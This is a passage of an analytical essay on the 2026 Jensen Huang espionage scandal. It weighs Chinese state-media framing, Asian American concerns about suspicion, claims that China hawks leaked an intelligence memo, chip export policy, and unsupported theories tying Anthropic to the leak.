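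Kuo's description fits the first two weeks better than it fits November 12. That day another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the United States should stop fabricating spy narratives and looking for excuses to impose a technology blockade, according to *外交部：美方应当停止编造所谓的间谍叙事* (2026), a report of her briefing by the Chinese business site 每经网. AFP's *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026) also treated the remark as an accusation against Washington, and the remark is plainly a claim about motive. But Mao named no politician, party or newspaper, and she immediately added that the two governments were in close contact about meetings between their presidents. By then the Global Times had named Elizabeth Warren, suggested that insiders were feeding stories to the press and asked who stood to gain.

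China's official position is that the allegation is false and Washington is using it as a pretext. The theories about American party politics and racial suspicion come from a newspaper that the government can disown if they become awkward, so it matters whether a writer attributes them to the newspaper or to "China".

### Anonymous evidence

The Global Times commentary is strongest on the evidence. It said that the public had seen no hard proof of the central allegations, which relied on unnamed sources and on material that reporters could not verify, and that Singapore's government had denied one report about its own officials' suspicions. The same day, the paper's Chinese edition, 环球时报, complained in *黄仁勋出轨，还能扯上中国？* (2026) (roughly, "Jensen Huang had an affair, and that involves China too?") that American media had all but equated Huang's admission of an affair with an admission that China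 had infiltrated him, although he had not named the woman.

Jensen Huang has since testified about his relationship with Alice Huang, so the complaint about her name no longer applies. The complaint about the lack of proof has held up well. In *Chinese state paper suggests Jensen Huang probe is politically motivated*, Percival (2026) criticized the commentary but noted that nobody had publicly established that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Later in November, US officials themselves voiced doubt. Kuo, who thinks a China hawk probably leaked the assessment, says the public case still relies on people whom officials briefed on an intelligence memo.

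Still, thin public evidence is normal in espionage cases, because agencies seldom reveal how they learned something. It justifies writing "suspected spy" but not calling the accusation a "smear," as the ministry did, which implies that the accusers know the charge is false or do not care whether it is.

The commentary also mentions the alleged diversion of AI chips in only one clause, although that part of the case depends much less on anonymous officials. Feng (2026) pointed out in *The defense of Jensen Huang begins in Beijing* that the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, had published a report tying Megaspeed to a network of shell companies in September, weeks before the scandal. The US government later confirmed its criminal investigation of Megaspeed on the record. Neither the report's findings nor the investigation would be undermined if Alice Huang were innocent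 of spying.

The Global Times also relaxed its standard of proof when an unsourced claim suited it. After Nvidia reinstated Huang, its *Jensen Huang’s dramatic reinstatement* (2026) treated the board's finding that his return posed no national security risk as "clearly a conclusion" about the spy allegations. The board had not said whether Alice Huang was a spy, and it relied on assurances from unnamed officials, the kind of evidence the newspaper had rejected two weeks earlier.

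### Timing and beneficiaries

The November 9 commentary asked, "Why are these allegations surfacing now?" but did not answer. The Chinese edition, 环球时报, was more explicit. It noted that the Times had published its story around the US midterm elections, just as relations between Washington and Beijing were improving, and reported that some analysts suspected a deliberate leak. It wrote that whenever relations begin to recover, someone tends to fire a shot from behind.

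The newspaper cited as an example the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023, which led Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, to call off a trip to Beijing. It says the scare turned out to be a farce and that no American has apologized for it. The comparison is selective, because although the Pentagon later said the balloon had not collected intelligence while over the country, US officials continued to describe it as built for surveillance.

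The timing gives the suspicion some support. The espionage claim appeared five days before an election, when the relationship had already been public for a year. Kuo reports that one observer in Shanghai thinks the leakers waited because they expected Democrats to win the midterms, which would leave Trump too weak to protect Huang, and because they hoped a scandal would stop Trump from agreeing to Chinese demands at the Shenzhen summit. Some of Huang's American defenders give a similar explanation.

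However, Xi's visit to Washington, the midterms and the Shenzhen summit were so close together that autumn that the timing of the story would have looked suspicious in almost any week. There is also an ordinary explanation for why the story came out after the relationship had been public for so long. Reporters had been working on Megaspeed for a year and eventually learned more.

Supporters of tighter chip controls did benefit from the scandal. On November 9, one day after Huang's email, Warren and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, issued a joint statement calling for tougher limits on chip exports. Chen Hong, who directs an institute at East China Normal University, told the Global Times that lawmakers were turning "an unresolved personal matter into political leverage," as Deng reported. That is a fair criticism of how quickly they acted. But the benefit proves less than the newspaper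 implies, because people who use an event did not necessarily arrange it. Percival found that Chen offered no evidence that politicians had orchestrated the controversy or interfered with the investigation.

### The charge of political targeting

The commentary describes a sequence in which media outlets amplify insiders' claims and present them as a threat to national security, politicians join in, and the public passes judgment before any investigation has finished. Another Global Times article from the same day, *US media’s ‘Chinese spy’ allegations after Nvidia CEO admits to affair* (Li, 2026), quotes a Chinese expert who calls the coverage a classic case of "presumption of guilt." Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Deng that the allegations followed "McCarthyist logic," a reference to Joseph McCarthy, the senator who in the early 1950s accused many Americans of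 communist loyalties on little or no evidence.

After Huang resigned, the Global Times developed the point in *Today Jensen Huang, tomorrow who?* (2026). It quoted Charles Schumer's demand for answers about how people at Nvidia "may have put U.S. national security at risk" and argued that the accusation depended on the word "may". Huang had lobbied for chip exports, had reportedly been close to a suspected agent and had done business with China. Each fact might endanger national security, so together they sounded damning, although nobody had shown that any of them did.

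That warning is reasonable, because three possibilities do not establish a fact. But "may" is also accurate for an unproven allegation, and an inquiry has to start from something that may have happened. The objection applies to people who draw conclusions without waiting for the inquiry. Some lawmakers did this, including John Moolenaar, who was already linking the affair to export policy on the day Huang resigned.

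Scott's opening statement at the December hearing has elements of both. *Tim Scott Rips Scandal-Plagued Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in Opening Statement* (Nash, 2026) reports that he told Huang "the single best defense for an innocent man is the truth" and promised to find out whether anyone had jeopardized national security "wittingly or unwittingly." Those lines leave room for Huang's innocence, but Scott also spoke of a cleanup and a coverup, which assumed there was a problem before Huang had answered any questions.

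Huang's treatment over the following weeks does not look much like McCarthyism. The president lobbied to get him his job back, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by him. James Lewis, a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought the damage to chip technology was probably minimal, but he asked why the United States put up with aggressive Chinese espionage. A government bent on an anti-China purge would presumably have started with public criticism, but Lewis noted that there had "not even been a public rebuke," as Feng reports.

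The Global Times kept to its theory despite Huang's return, predicting that the next witch hunts might come as investigation letters, delayed export licenses, congressional hearings and media exposés. It argued that these need not confirm anything, because uncertainty alone makes companies censor themselves. The argument has some merit, since a company that expects a subpoena over a lawful sale may decide not to make the sale. But the list covers nearly every way a legislature or regulator supervises an industry. If all of them count as witch hunts, no inquiry into Nvidia's business in China could be legitimate.

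### Chinese ancestry and suspicion

The most serious claim concerns race. Huang was born in Taiwan and is a US citizen. The Global Times asked whether, when an American entrepreneur does business in China, people see him first as an American or as "an ethnic Chinese person who must face extra scrutiny." Percival noted that the newspaper offered no evidence that Huang's ethnicity had influenced investigators. None has emerged since. The reasons lawmakers have given for questioning him would apply to a chief executive of any background.

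The evidence is stronger for a separate claim, that the scandal has harmed other people of Asian descent. On November 11 the Asian American Journalists Association objected to jokes about Chinese surnames in headlines. AAJA (2026) singled out The Economist's "Two Huangs don't make a right" and the New York Post's front page, "HUANG HUANG BANG BANG," and urged editors not to cast suspicion on whole communities. It also called reporting on espionage allegations "legitimate and important."

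*Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, collected accounts from workplaces. April Moh, a board member of the civil rights group Stand with Asian Americans, said women in technology had told her that colleagues questioned them about laptop security when they visited China. Someone had jokingly asked another woman whether she was a spy. People also shared a collage of chief executives with their Asian partners on social media. Rachel Lee, the group's president, said the case fit a long-standing narrative in which Asians are "perpetual foreigners, untrustworthy, disloyal."

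These individual accounts do not show how common such treatment has become, but the stereotype behind them is old. May-lee Chai, a writer who teaches at San Francisco State University, told Tang that it dates to the Page Act of 1875, which restricted immigration from Asia and barred women coming for prostitution. Congress passed it seven years before the Chinese Exclusion Act. By the early twentieth century, the Asian seductress or spy was becoming a stock figure in Hollywood films.

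The more recent precedent is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018, during Trump's first term, to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. In 2021, MIT Technology Review identified 77 cases under the program. Nearly 90 percent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, and prosecutors had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants. In a growing share of the cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding ties to China and did not allege spying. The department ended the program in February 2022.

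The initiative affected some people who were never charged. One was Jane Ying Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University who had lived in the United States for 40 years and came under federal investigation in 2019. She died by suicide in 2024, at 60, and critics say the initiative contributed to her death, according to Tang.

That record explains why many Asian Americans reacted to the Nvidia news with dread. KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* reports the same fear among technology workers. The record is weaker evidence about Huang. The initiative's academic cases often began with paperwork, such as a grant form that did not mention a Chinese university, whereas Huang's began with an intelligence assessment of someone close to him and an existing export investigation of her former company. Officials' history of unfair prosecutions is a reason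 to check a new allegation more closely, but it cannot show whether the allegation is true.

Asian American groups have mostly kept these questions apart. John Wang, who founded the Asian American Business Development Center, writes that Huang "is responsible for his own conduct, and that should not be dodged." He complains in *One Man's Fall Should Not Stain 24 Million* that when a white chief executive resigns in a scandal, people do not ask whether white Americans are fit to run companies. The Global Times combines the questions, using the prejudice Asian Americans face as a reason to dismiss the inquiry. A reader can accept everything that Wang, Lee and the journalists' association say about stereotypes and still want Congress to find out where Megaspeed's chips went.

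### A quarrel between Democrats and the administration

The last claim has turned out to be the weakest. The commentary says the administration is pushing AI investment and data centers while some Democrats want to slow them down, and that Warren had long wanted Huang to testify but lacked the power to compel him. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, went further and called Huang "a political sacrificial lamb" in infighting between the two parties. According to Feng, Hu wrote that the affair was an American stunt with "absolutely nothing to do with China."

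The main evidence against this account is in the commentary itself, which reports that "three House chairmen" wanted Huang to brief them privately but leaves out that all three are Republicans, like the president. Republican senators were also among Huang's harshest questioners at the Senate hearing, as Mollman and Feldman describe. Warren's questions at that hearing had little to do with how much electricity data centers use.

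The newspaper soon dropped the claim without saying so. One day after the commentary, Chen told its readers that lawmakers "from both US political parties" had rushed to exploit the affair. By December 2, the Global Times editorial *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026) was citing Politico on the "bipartisan fury" in Congress, which it compared to "McCarthy-style hysteria." Sputnik's readers got only the first version of the story.

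The commentary could still prove right on one point, its suggestion that subpoenas would come more easily once Democrats ran both chambers. Democrats plan to widen the inquiries in January, though mainly to question Trump's cabinet.

The December editorial also disagreed with Huang. It called his wish to supply America first "zero-sum" and said his basic aims were broadly the same as those of the lawmakers attacking him. It then argued that US restrictions had only sped up the development of China's own technology. That fits poorly with the earlier alarm about a "blockade," because if the controls help China, Beijing has little reason to mind when Congress finds an excuse to tighten them.

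### Unofficial reactions in China

Opinion was more varied outside the state media. Several topics about the affair trended on the social platform Weibo on November 9. The headline of The Straits Times' *Chinese media, public decry Nvidia boss allegations* (2026), an AFP report, suggests public outrage, but most of the people AFP interviewed on the streets of Beijing had not heard about the affair and doubted that Huang had links to a Chinese spy. One man said it was not "a big deal," and a retiree named Wen thought it "a real shame" that someone so widely admired in China had been caught cheating. These interviews are too few to represent Chinese public opinion, but they are a useful check on the newspapers' coverage.

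Popular commentators often sounded like the Global Times. The blogger known as Chairman Rabbit published a long essay calling the scandal a "witch hunt" that served four agendas: against AI, Trump, technology capital and China. Zhou, who summarized the essay in English in *One Scandal, Four Agendas* (2026), found its conclusion "a bit hasty." Zhou agreed that witch hunts against Chinese scientists had once been a serious problem in the United States but doubted that Huang was a typical case. After the Senate hearing, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Niu Tanqin, "The Disciplining of Jensen Huang Has Begun," spread widely on Chinese social media. ChinaTechNews' *How Beijing's Top Propaganda Proxy Turned Jensen Huang's Brutal Senate Grilling* (2026) presents the essay as semi-official propaganda meant to weaken trust in American institutions. The site is openly hostile to the essay, and the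 essay's popularity does not show that officials ordered it.

Kuo found a wide range of theories even among Chinese people who follow Washington closely. Many blamed a conspiracy of China hawks. Many also assumed that racism made Americans quick to accept that Alice Huang was a spy, and led some to suspect that Jensen Huang wanted to sell chips to China because he is ethnically Chinese.

Another theory, the reverse of the witch hunt argument, is that Beijing planned the scandal. The relationship was easy to see, and a trained agent of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, would have hidden it better, so perhaps she was supposed to get caught. Chinese history has many stories of rulers who defeated an enemy by making him distrust his best general. Exposing the relationship would likewise turn Washington against the head of its most important AI company, and might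 even burst the AI boom on which much of the US economy depends.

Kuo calls this "a wild theory" and says he would be surprised if Beijing had intended it, because Chinese leaders know that the world's financial systems are closely connected. A crash on Wall Street would hurt China too. The plan would also have sacrificed the most effective American advocate of selling chips to Chinese companies. That loss may be smaller than it sounds, since Feng notes that Beijing has itself held back large imports of Nvidia's H200, but it would still be strange to give up such an advocate on purpose. The theory also assumes that an agent would have been professionally trained. Feng points out that Beijing has a history of pressuring or recruiting well-placed Chinese citizens abroad, and such an amateur might be careless without anyone having planned it.

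## The argument that China hawks used a leak against Huang

Some Americans share the suspicion Kaiser Kuo heard in China, that China hawks engineered the scandal. They fall into two camps. Huang's defenders, mostly in the technology industry and on the right, think officials leaked classified intelligence to remove an adviser who was giving Trump good advice about chips. Critics on the left think hawks used the story to tie AI companies more closely to the national security state, and they trust Huang no more than they trust his opponents.

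### Sacks and the leaked memo

The best-known defender is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI. On November 13, the day after Huang resigned, Sacks wrote on X that the spy narrative was already collapsing. In the post, which the conservative forum Free Republic reproduced as *The Alice Huang spy narrative is collapsing, agencies say no evidence* (Sacks, 2026), he said there was no "clear & convincing evidence" that Alice Huang was a Chinese spy. He cited doubts from the attorney general, the CIA, the director of national intelligence and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. He wrote that the only crime "we know for sure happened" was the leak of a classified memo, and he called for an investigation.

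A Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *Rubio Lit the Match On the Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026) said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had commissioned that memo in the spring because he thought Trump needed to know about the intelligence on Alice Huang. The memo's contents reached the press months later.

Alexander Muse, a conservative newsletter writer, developed Sacks's remarks into a full argument in *Why Did the Intel Community Leak the Dubious Jensen Huang Spy Story* (Muse, 2026). He quotes Sacks as saying on the All-In podcast that people hostile to Huang "broke the law in order to leak it, in order to take him down." Muse argues that their real grievance was Huang's access to the president. In his account, Trump listened to Huang and approved the H200 sales. Nobody in the national security establishment could overrule Trump, but officials who had lost the argument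 could still make Huang too much of a liability for Trump to keep as an adviser.

Muse credits the investor Chamath Palihapitiya with explaining how a leaker could do this without the power to fire anyone. Once the affair and the spy claim were public, the board had to find out how much Huang had told the company and its auditors about his involvement with a customer's executive. A director who thought the espionage claim was nonsense might still feel obliged to act on the failure to disclose. Taking Huang's calls would also hurt Trump politically.

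The best evidence of a motive is a former administration official's remark to the Washington Post that Huang's opponents "wanted to destroy the influence Jensen had over the president." Ken Klippenstein, an independent journalist, quotes the remark in *Jensen Huang Spy Story Is a Hoax* (Klippenstein, 2026) and describes the dispute over Huang as a proxy for a larger one inside the cabinet. Rubio, Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to blacklist companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, especially Megaspeed. Lutnick resisted, warning that this would "start a trade war with China."

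That account makes it plausible that someone leaked the memo to win a policy fight, but it does not identify the leaker. It also rests partly on an unnamed official, and Huang's defenders distrust such sources when the subject is Alice Huang. Klippenstein blames Rubio outright and reports that Rubio repeatedly declined to answer questions about his role. The Journal's story, as Political Wire quotes it, says only that the memo's contents "later leaked publicly." Many people may have seen the document after Rubio circulated it.

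### The warning Huang never received

Muse also asks why officials did not warn Huang. He compares Huang to Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat. A suspected Chinese agent, Christine Fang, cultivated Swalwell while he was a rising politician. The FBI gave Swalwell a defensive briefing and he cut off contact, whereas Huang got "a newspaper story." Muse argues that if the aim had been to protect secrets, a private warning would have protected them and left Huang free to advise the president.

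Huang's testimony that nobody in government gave him such a briefing supports the factual part of this argument. But the comparison with Swalwell helps the argument less than Muse suggests. Swalwell's briefing did not keep the story private, because current and former intelligence officials described it to reporters in 2020. He kept his House seat, but in 2023 the Republican speaker, Kevin McCarthy, denied him a place on the Intelligence Committee over the same episode.

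The silence may also have an innocent explanation. Klippenstein reports that the FBI had been looking at Alice Huang for more than a year. Warning Jensen Huang would have risked alerting her, and investigators could not be sure how he would react. Congress could fairly ask whether that was a good reason, but the people who decided not to warn him were not necessarily the people who later talked to the press.

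The complaint that the FBI should have warned Huang is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the spy story was baseless. Counterintelligence officers give defensive briefings when they have a suspicion, long before they have proof, so anyone who makes the complaint is conceding that the intelligence was worrying enough to act on.

### Whether the leak was a crime

Sacks is probably right that the leak broke the law, but a leak is not illegal just because the material was classified, as the Federation of American Scientists, a research group with a long-running interest in government secrecy, explains in *Not All Leaks of Classified Information Violate the Law*. US law specifically protects some kinds of classified information, including communications intelligence, the identities of covert agents and the design of nuclear weapons. Prosecutors have brought most leak cases under the Espionage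 Act. Its main provisions cover information about the "national defense," a vaguer category than "classified information," which they never mention. Courts have also required proof of criminal intent.

Communications intelligence is what agencies learn by intercepting other people's messages. Section 798 of the federal criminal code makes it a felony, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly disclose it to someone who is not authorized to have it. The law makes no exception for an official who believes that the public ought to know. Muse has good reason to rely on this section, because the New York Times attributed its first story to "people briefed on the surveillance," and Klippenstein says the case began with intercepts by the National Security Agency.

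Prosecutors would have to establish who spoke and what they revealed. An official who told a reporter that colleagues were worried about Alice Huang would have disclosed less than one who described intercepted messages. Someone with the authority to declassify the material might also have approved the disclosure. Sacks's "for sure" goes too far, since nobody has been charged over the leak, just as nobody has been charged over Megaspeed.

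In *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026), Branko Marcetic of the socialist magazine Jacobin thinks the government's apparent lack of interest is suspicious. He notes that this administration has pursued leakers zealously and that Rubio has called them "criminals," yet neither seems bothered by this leak. The case against James Comey, a former FBI director, supports the contrast. Khoroushi's *Just the Docs* (2026) explains that prosecutors accuse Comey of violating the Espionage Act through an alleged leak in 2016. The legal site Just Security posted the newly unsealed charging document on October 29, the day the Times published its first story. One might expect a government that brings a case over a ten-year-old leak to want to know who had just embarrassed the president. However, leak inquiries usually begin in secret, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that no inquiry is under way.

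Sacks's line about the only known crime has a precedent. In 2009 news reports described a wiretapped conversation in which Jane Harman, a Democratic congresswoman, allegedly agreed to seek leniency for two former officials of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, in return for help becoming chair of the House Intelligence Committee. FAS remarked that the "single identifiable crime" in the story was the disclosure of the classified conversation. It also doubted that there had been a bargain, because Harman and the lobbyists already wanted the same things. Huang's defenders can likewise argue that he needed no inducement to lobby, because he had an obvious commercial motive.

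### The policy Huang's defenders want to protect

Sacks and Muse object to the leak partly because they think Huang was right about chips. They defend a policy that gives American companies and their allies the newest chips, while letting approved Chinese customers buy older ones, such as the H200, under license.

The argument for selling China any AI chips at all starts with software. Engineers who have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's chips would have to rework much of their code to switch to Huawei's. Most Chinese companies have no strong reason to do that if they can buy an American chip that is good enough. A ban removes that option and gives Huawei a captive market.

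The other half of the case is that each order Nvidia wins in China deprives Huawei of money for research on its next chip, and of customers who would report faults in its software and build tools for it. In Muse's summary, licensed sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology and "starve Huawei" of what it needs to catch up. Lutnick, according to Klippenstein, defended the sales more crudely, as a way to keep Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." The US government's 25 percent share of H200 sales is a secondary benefit.

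Sacks says this is not radical, because both the Biden and Trump administrations distinguished between leading-edge chips and lesser ones. They did, but they set different limits, and the H200 exceeded those that Trump inherited. The precedent supports distinguishing between chips but does not show that the H200 should be allowed.

For the policy to work, the chips must also be good enough that Chinese companies prefer them to Huawei's, but far enough behind that American companies keep their lead. As Huawei improves, Nvidia will need to offer better chips to keep its customers, and Washington will come under pressure to keep raising the limit. Dependence gives the United States leverage only if it might one day cut off the supply, and that possibility gives Beijing a reason to support Huawei however many Nvidia chips it allows in. How much the sales would slow Huawei is disputed.

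### What critics say to Sacks

The angriest reply came from Joe Scarborough, a host on the news channel MS NOW. On November 24, the day after Nvidia reinstated Huang, he accused Sacks of not caring what Huang "gave to China," according to Raw Story's *MS NOW's Scarborough blows his top on Trump AI advisor* (2026). He also suggested that Sacks, who was born in South Africa, could go back there, an insult that added nothing to his argument. Scarborough assumed that Huang had given China something, which nobody has shown. But he had a point about Sacks's priorities, since Sacks had long presented AI as a contest with China and now seemed more troubled by how the allegation got out than by whether it was true.

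Other critics offered evidence. Charlie Sykes, a conservative commentator who opposes Trump, quoted a November 22 Times report in *The Spy Who Shagged Us. The President Who Let Her* (Sykes, 2026). The Times reported that Alice Huang had "continuous contacts" with China's Ministry of State Security during her relationship with Jensen Huang, and that US intelligence included shipping records showing her role in a network of companies. Two days later, Greg Sargent of The New Republic made a similar case in *Transcript* (Sargent, 2026), saying new leaks suggested that intelligence officials were still deeply concerned about the threat Huang might pose.

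The shipping records are the most useful evidence here because they could be tested in court and do not depend on anyone's opinion of Alice Huang's loyalties. But the public knows about them only through further anonymous sources, so Huang's defenders could reply that the critics were answering a complaint about leaks with more leaks.

Sacks overstates his evidence. He asked about "clear & convincing evidence," a demanding legal standard, and undecided officials do support answering "no." But their uncertainty does not clear Alice Huang. Muse notes that Himes left a classified briefing unsure whether she was a spy and wondered aloud whether she was a "useful idiot," meaning someone who serves a government's purposes without realizing it. That possibility alone would concern a national security official.

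Trump went further than Sacks and claimed that Huang had been "exonerated from wrongdoing." Attorney General Todd Blanche offered some support on November 24, in the most helpful official statement Huang's defenders have, when he told reporters that federal agencies had reached a "collective consensus" that the affair posed no national security risk. But when a reporter asked whether the Justice Department had investigated Huang, Blanche said he did not understand the question and asked, "For what?" (Gooding, 2026, *DOJ Pressed on Trump’s Claim Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was ‘Exonerated’*).

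The next day, Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter in reporting that the department had never formally investigated Huang, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). An exoneration normally follows an investigation, and Blanche did not explain the basis for the consensus, though the agencies may well have been right about the risk.

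### An improper leak can still be accurate

The illegality of the leak gives little reason to doubt its contents, though Sacks's defenders sometimes treat it as one. A leaker who breaks the law and acts out of spite can still pass on a genuine document.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which defends journalists' rights, describes a case from Trump's second term in which this happened. The Times and the Washington Post used leaks to report that intelligence agencies did not believe Trump's claims about Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Attorney General Pam Bondi and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, called the reports false and argued that the government needed to be able to pursue the leakers, including by subpoenaing journalists. The government later released the underlying memo, which confirmed the newspapers' reports.

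That example shows that officials can be wrong or dishonest when they deny a leaked story, but not that Rubio's memo was right. A newspaper can accurately report a document that overstates the intelligence behind it, and several officials have suggested that this memo does. Muse handles the distinction better than Sacks's post does. He argues that "a real counterintelligence concern, disclosed at its most damaging angle," would be enough to ruin Huang, and does not claim that anyone forged the memo. His accusation is more careful and harder to answer, but it accepts that the concern was real.

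Muse writes that Article II, which vests executive power in the president, lets the president decide whom to listen to, and that officials who disagree can write a memo, brief their superiors, resign or persuade Congress to change the law. The problem with this argument is that Rubio did give the administration a memo, and little happened. An official could then have gone to the congressional intelligence committees, which can see classified material. Muse is right that this would have been better than calling a reporter, particularly because Chinese intelligence may have learned from the story that the United States was listening.

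But Muse overstates what the leakers achieved by calling it a "veto." Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and helped him get it back three days after Muse's article appeared. The leak made it politically harder for the president to take Huang's advice but did not prevent him from doing so. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, so its members have their own reasons to ask who was shaping export policy.

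### The argument from the left

Tobita Chow, a progressive analyst of China policy, thinks the hawks were after more than Huang's access. He published *Nvidia’s China Contradiction Versus the National-Security Oligarchy* (Chow, 2026) on November 10, two days before Huang resigned. He argues that many national security leaders and AI executives are "eager for a merger." The security establishment hopes that AI will give the United States an advantage in an arms race with China, and that very rich technology executives will supply political support as discontent with its own leaders rises. The AI companies want protection from Chinese competitors and from populist anger at home. They may also want a bailout, which the Pentagon could fund, if the AI boom ends in a crash.

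Chow argues that Huang was an obstacle to the hawks because Nvidia's interests are divided. Most of its profits come from the American AI giants, but unlike most of the US technology sector, it could also earn a great deal in China, where buyers with limited access to its chips will pay inflated prices. Huang therefore lobbied against the export controls, and Trump, who wanted good relations with Xi for his own reasons, was receptive. Chow thinks hawks seized on the spy story as a chance to "discipline Nvidia," make the rest of the industry more obedient and push Trump toward a harder line.

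Marcetic is more cautious, writing that it is too early to be sure what happened and that the truth behind Huang's departure remains "murky." He is certain that the hawks had long distrusted Huang, who had publicly attacked them, and that they quickly used the scandal to demand tougher policies just as Trump was becoming more conciliatory toward Beijing. He also doubts that Nvidia would have pushed out such an admired chief executive over infidelity alone. That seems right, but the spy scandal and the infidelity were not the only issues. A second story, alleging a relationship with a subordinate, appeared within days of the first admission, and the directors had questions about what Huang had failed to tell them.

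The left-wing critics disagree completely with Sacks about the chip controls. Sacks wants to win a technological race by selling older chips, whereas Chow wants to end the race. Chow calls the chip ban the Biden administration's worst China policy and says Chinese leaders regard it as an attack on their country's "right to development," which one official statement listed among Beijing's red lines along with Taiwan. China responded with its own export controls, modeled partly on the American ones. They cover rare earths, metals that US arms manufacturers cannot easily do without. On this view, China would likely respond to a tougher American rule adopted because of the scandal with another restriction of its own.

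The policy Sacks defends would probably not address Chow's concern. A government that objects to being denied advanced chips is unlikely to be reassured by an American plan to keep its developers "addicted" to older ones.

Chow does not want Huang to win either. He writes that Huang probably "can't be trusted with US national security," and that the same goes for the other "AI oligarchs." He would prefer an economy that does not rely on AI as its only source of growth, and a security policy that does not rely on a technological arms race. He warns that progressives who have joined the outcry are unintentionally helping the hawks. Chow doesn't name any of them, but Warren, who attacks Nvidia's lobbying and wants tighter controls, is an obvious example. She could answer that corporate influence over export licenses is a problem even if the hawks complain about it too.

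Chow explains well why so many people in Washington were glad to see Huang in trouble, but his larger theory fits later events less neatly. If the aim was to purge Huang, the attempt failed within two weeks, and much of the technology industry campaigned for his return. Nvidia did set up a board committee on national security and export controls, which looks more like the discipline Chow predicted. But AI companies have not acted as a single political bloc, and some are spending heavily against one another.

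### The claims about Anthropic

Theories about the leak mention Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, more often than any other company. Marcetic lists "other enormous AI firms" among the winners from Huang's fall, and the Shanghai observer cited by Kuo and Kuo suggests that someone in a camp of Anthropic and China hawks leaked the assessment of Alice Huang.

It is easy to see why people suspect Anthropic of wanting Huang weakened, since he and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have disagreed on several issues. Huang wants to sell chips to China, while Anthropic supports tighter chip controls. He also favors "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and modify, whereas Anthropic sells access to closed models. In September, six weeks before the Times story, the two men disagreed publicly over whether AI development should slow down for safety reasons. *AI leaders clash over safety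 fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Amodei was among the executives calling for a slowdown, while Huang dismissed the worries as "made up."

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls. They would weaken its Chinese competitors by leaving them with fewer chips, and would reduce competition for scarce hardware. The company says that the policies it supports are not for its own benefit and would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That may be sincere, but it calls for the same caution as Nvidia's claim that chip sales serve the national interest, because each company supports a policy that would help its own business.

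The theory about the leak relies heavily on Anthropic's political donations. Anthropic (2026) announced on February 12 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and listed "smart export controls on AI chips" among the policies it hoped to promote. On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million and called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

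Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, which generally opposes strict AI regulation and is backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reports that Public First Action lobbies officials and supports two political action committees that give money to candidates. One committee backs Democrats and the other Republicans, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that, a week after Anthropic's first donation, the Democratic committee was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who favors AI safety rules.

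Anthropic says none of its $40 million paid for anything like that. It said in a July statement that both donations were exclusively for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate." The February announcement described the gift's purposes but did not mention that limit.

Even a strict limit would leave some indirect effect, because a donor who pays for a group's educational work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by June 30, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic's two gifts make up at most about 40 percent of the total, and the rest came from other donors. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, that Amodei also gave $1 million of his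 own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation. The company's statement about its own donations does not cover that gift.

The Shanghai observer claims more specifically that Anthropic's donations paid for advertisements supporting Republicans who wanted tougher export limits, including Brian Mast and John Moolenaar. Both men then signed the November 4 letter asking Huang to appear before Congress. Kuo confirmed the donations and the signatures but did not say he had confirmed the advertisements. Neither man appears in Reuters's partial list of candidates who received money from the linked committees. The claim could be true without contradicting Anthropic, because groups like Public First Action may legally run issue advertisements that do not ask for votes.

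Even so, Anthropic's donations would explain very little. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, two months before the company's first donation, and donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them. The three chairmen responsible for foreign affairs, intelligence and China had little need for a donor's encouragement to question Huang six days after the Times story.

The records show a clearer connection to Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who told Huang in December that he did not believe a word he said. Reuters found that the committees linked to Public First Action had given Ricketts money. Those donations are relevant when Ricketts argues for his export bill, as Nvidia's gift to the White House ballroom is when the administration approves a sale, but they are not evidence of who leaked the memo.

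### Gaining from a leak and causing it

No evidence found so far links Anthropic to the leak. Nobody has produced a message, a payment or a witness, or shown that anyone at the company had seen the memo, which circulated inside the administration. Kuo thinks a China hawk probably leaked the assessment, but considers the observer's claim of a wider plot involving several newspapers to be speculation. Many hawks have no connection to Anthropic, so evidence that a hawk in the government was responsible would not be evidence against the company.

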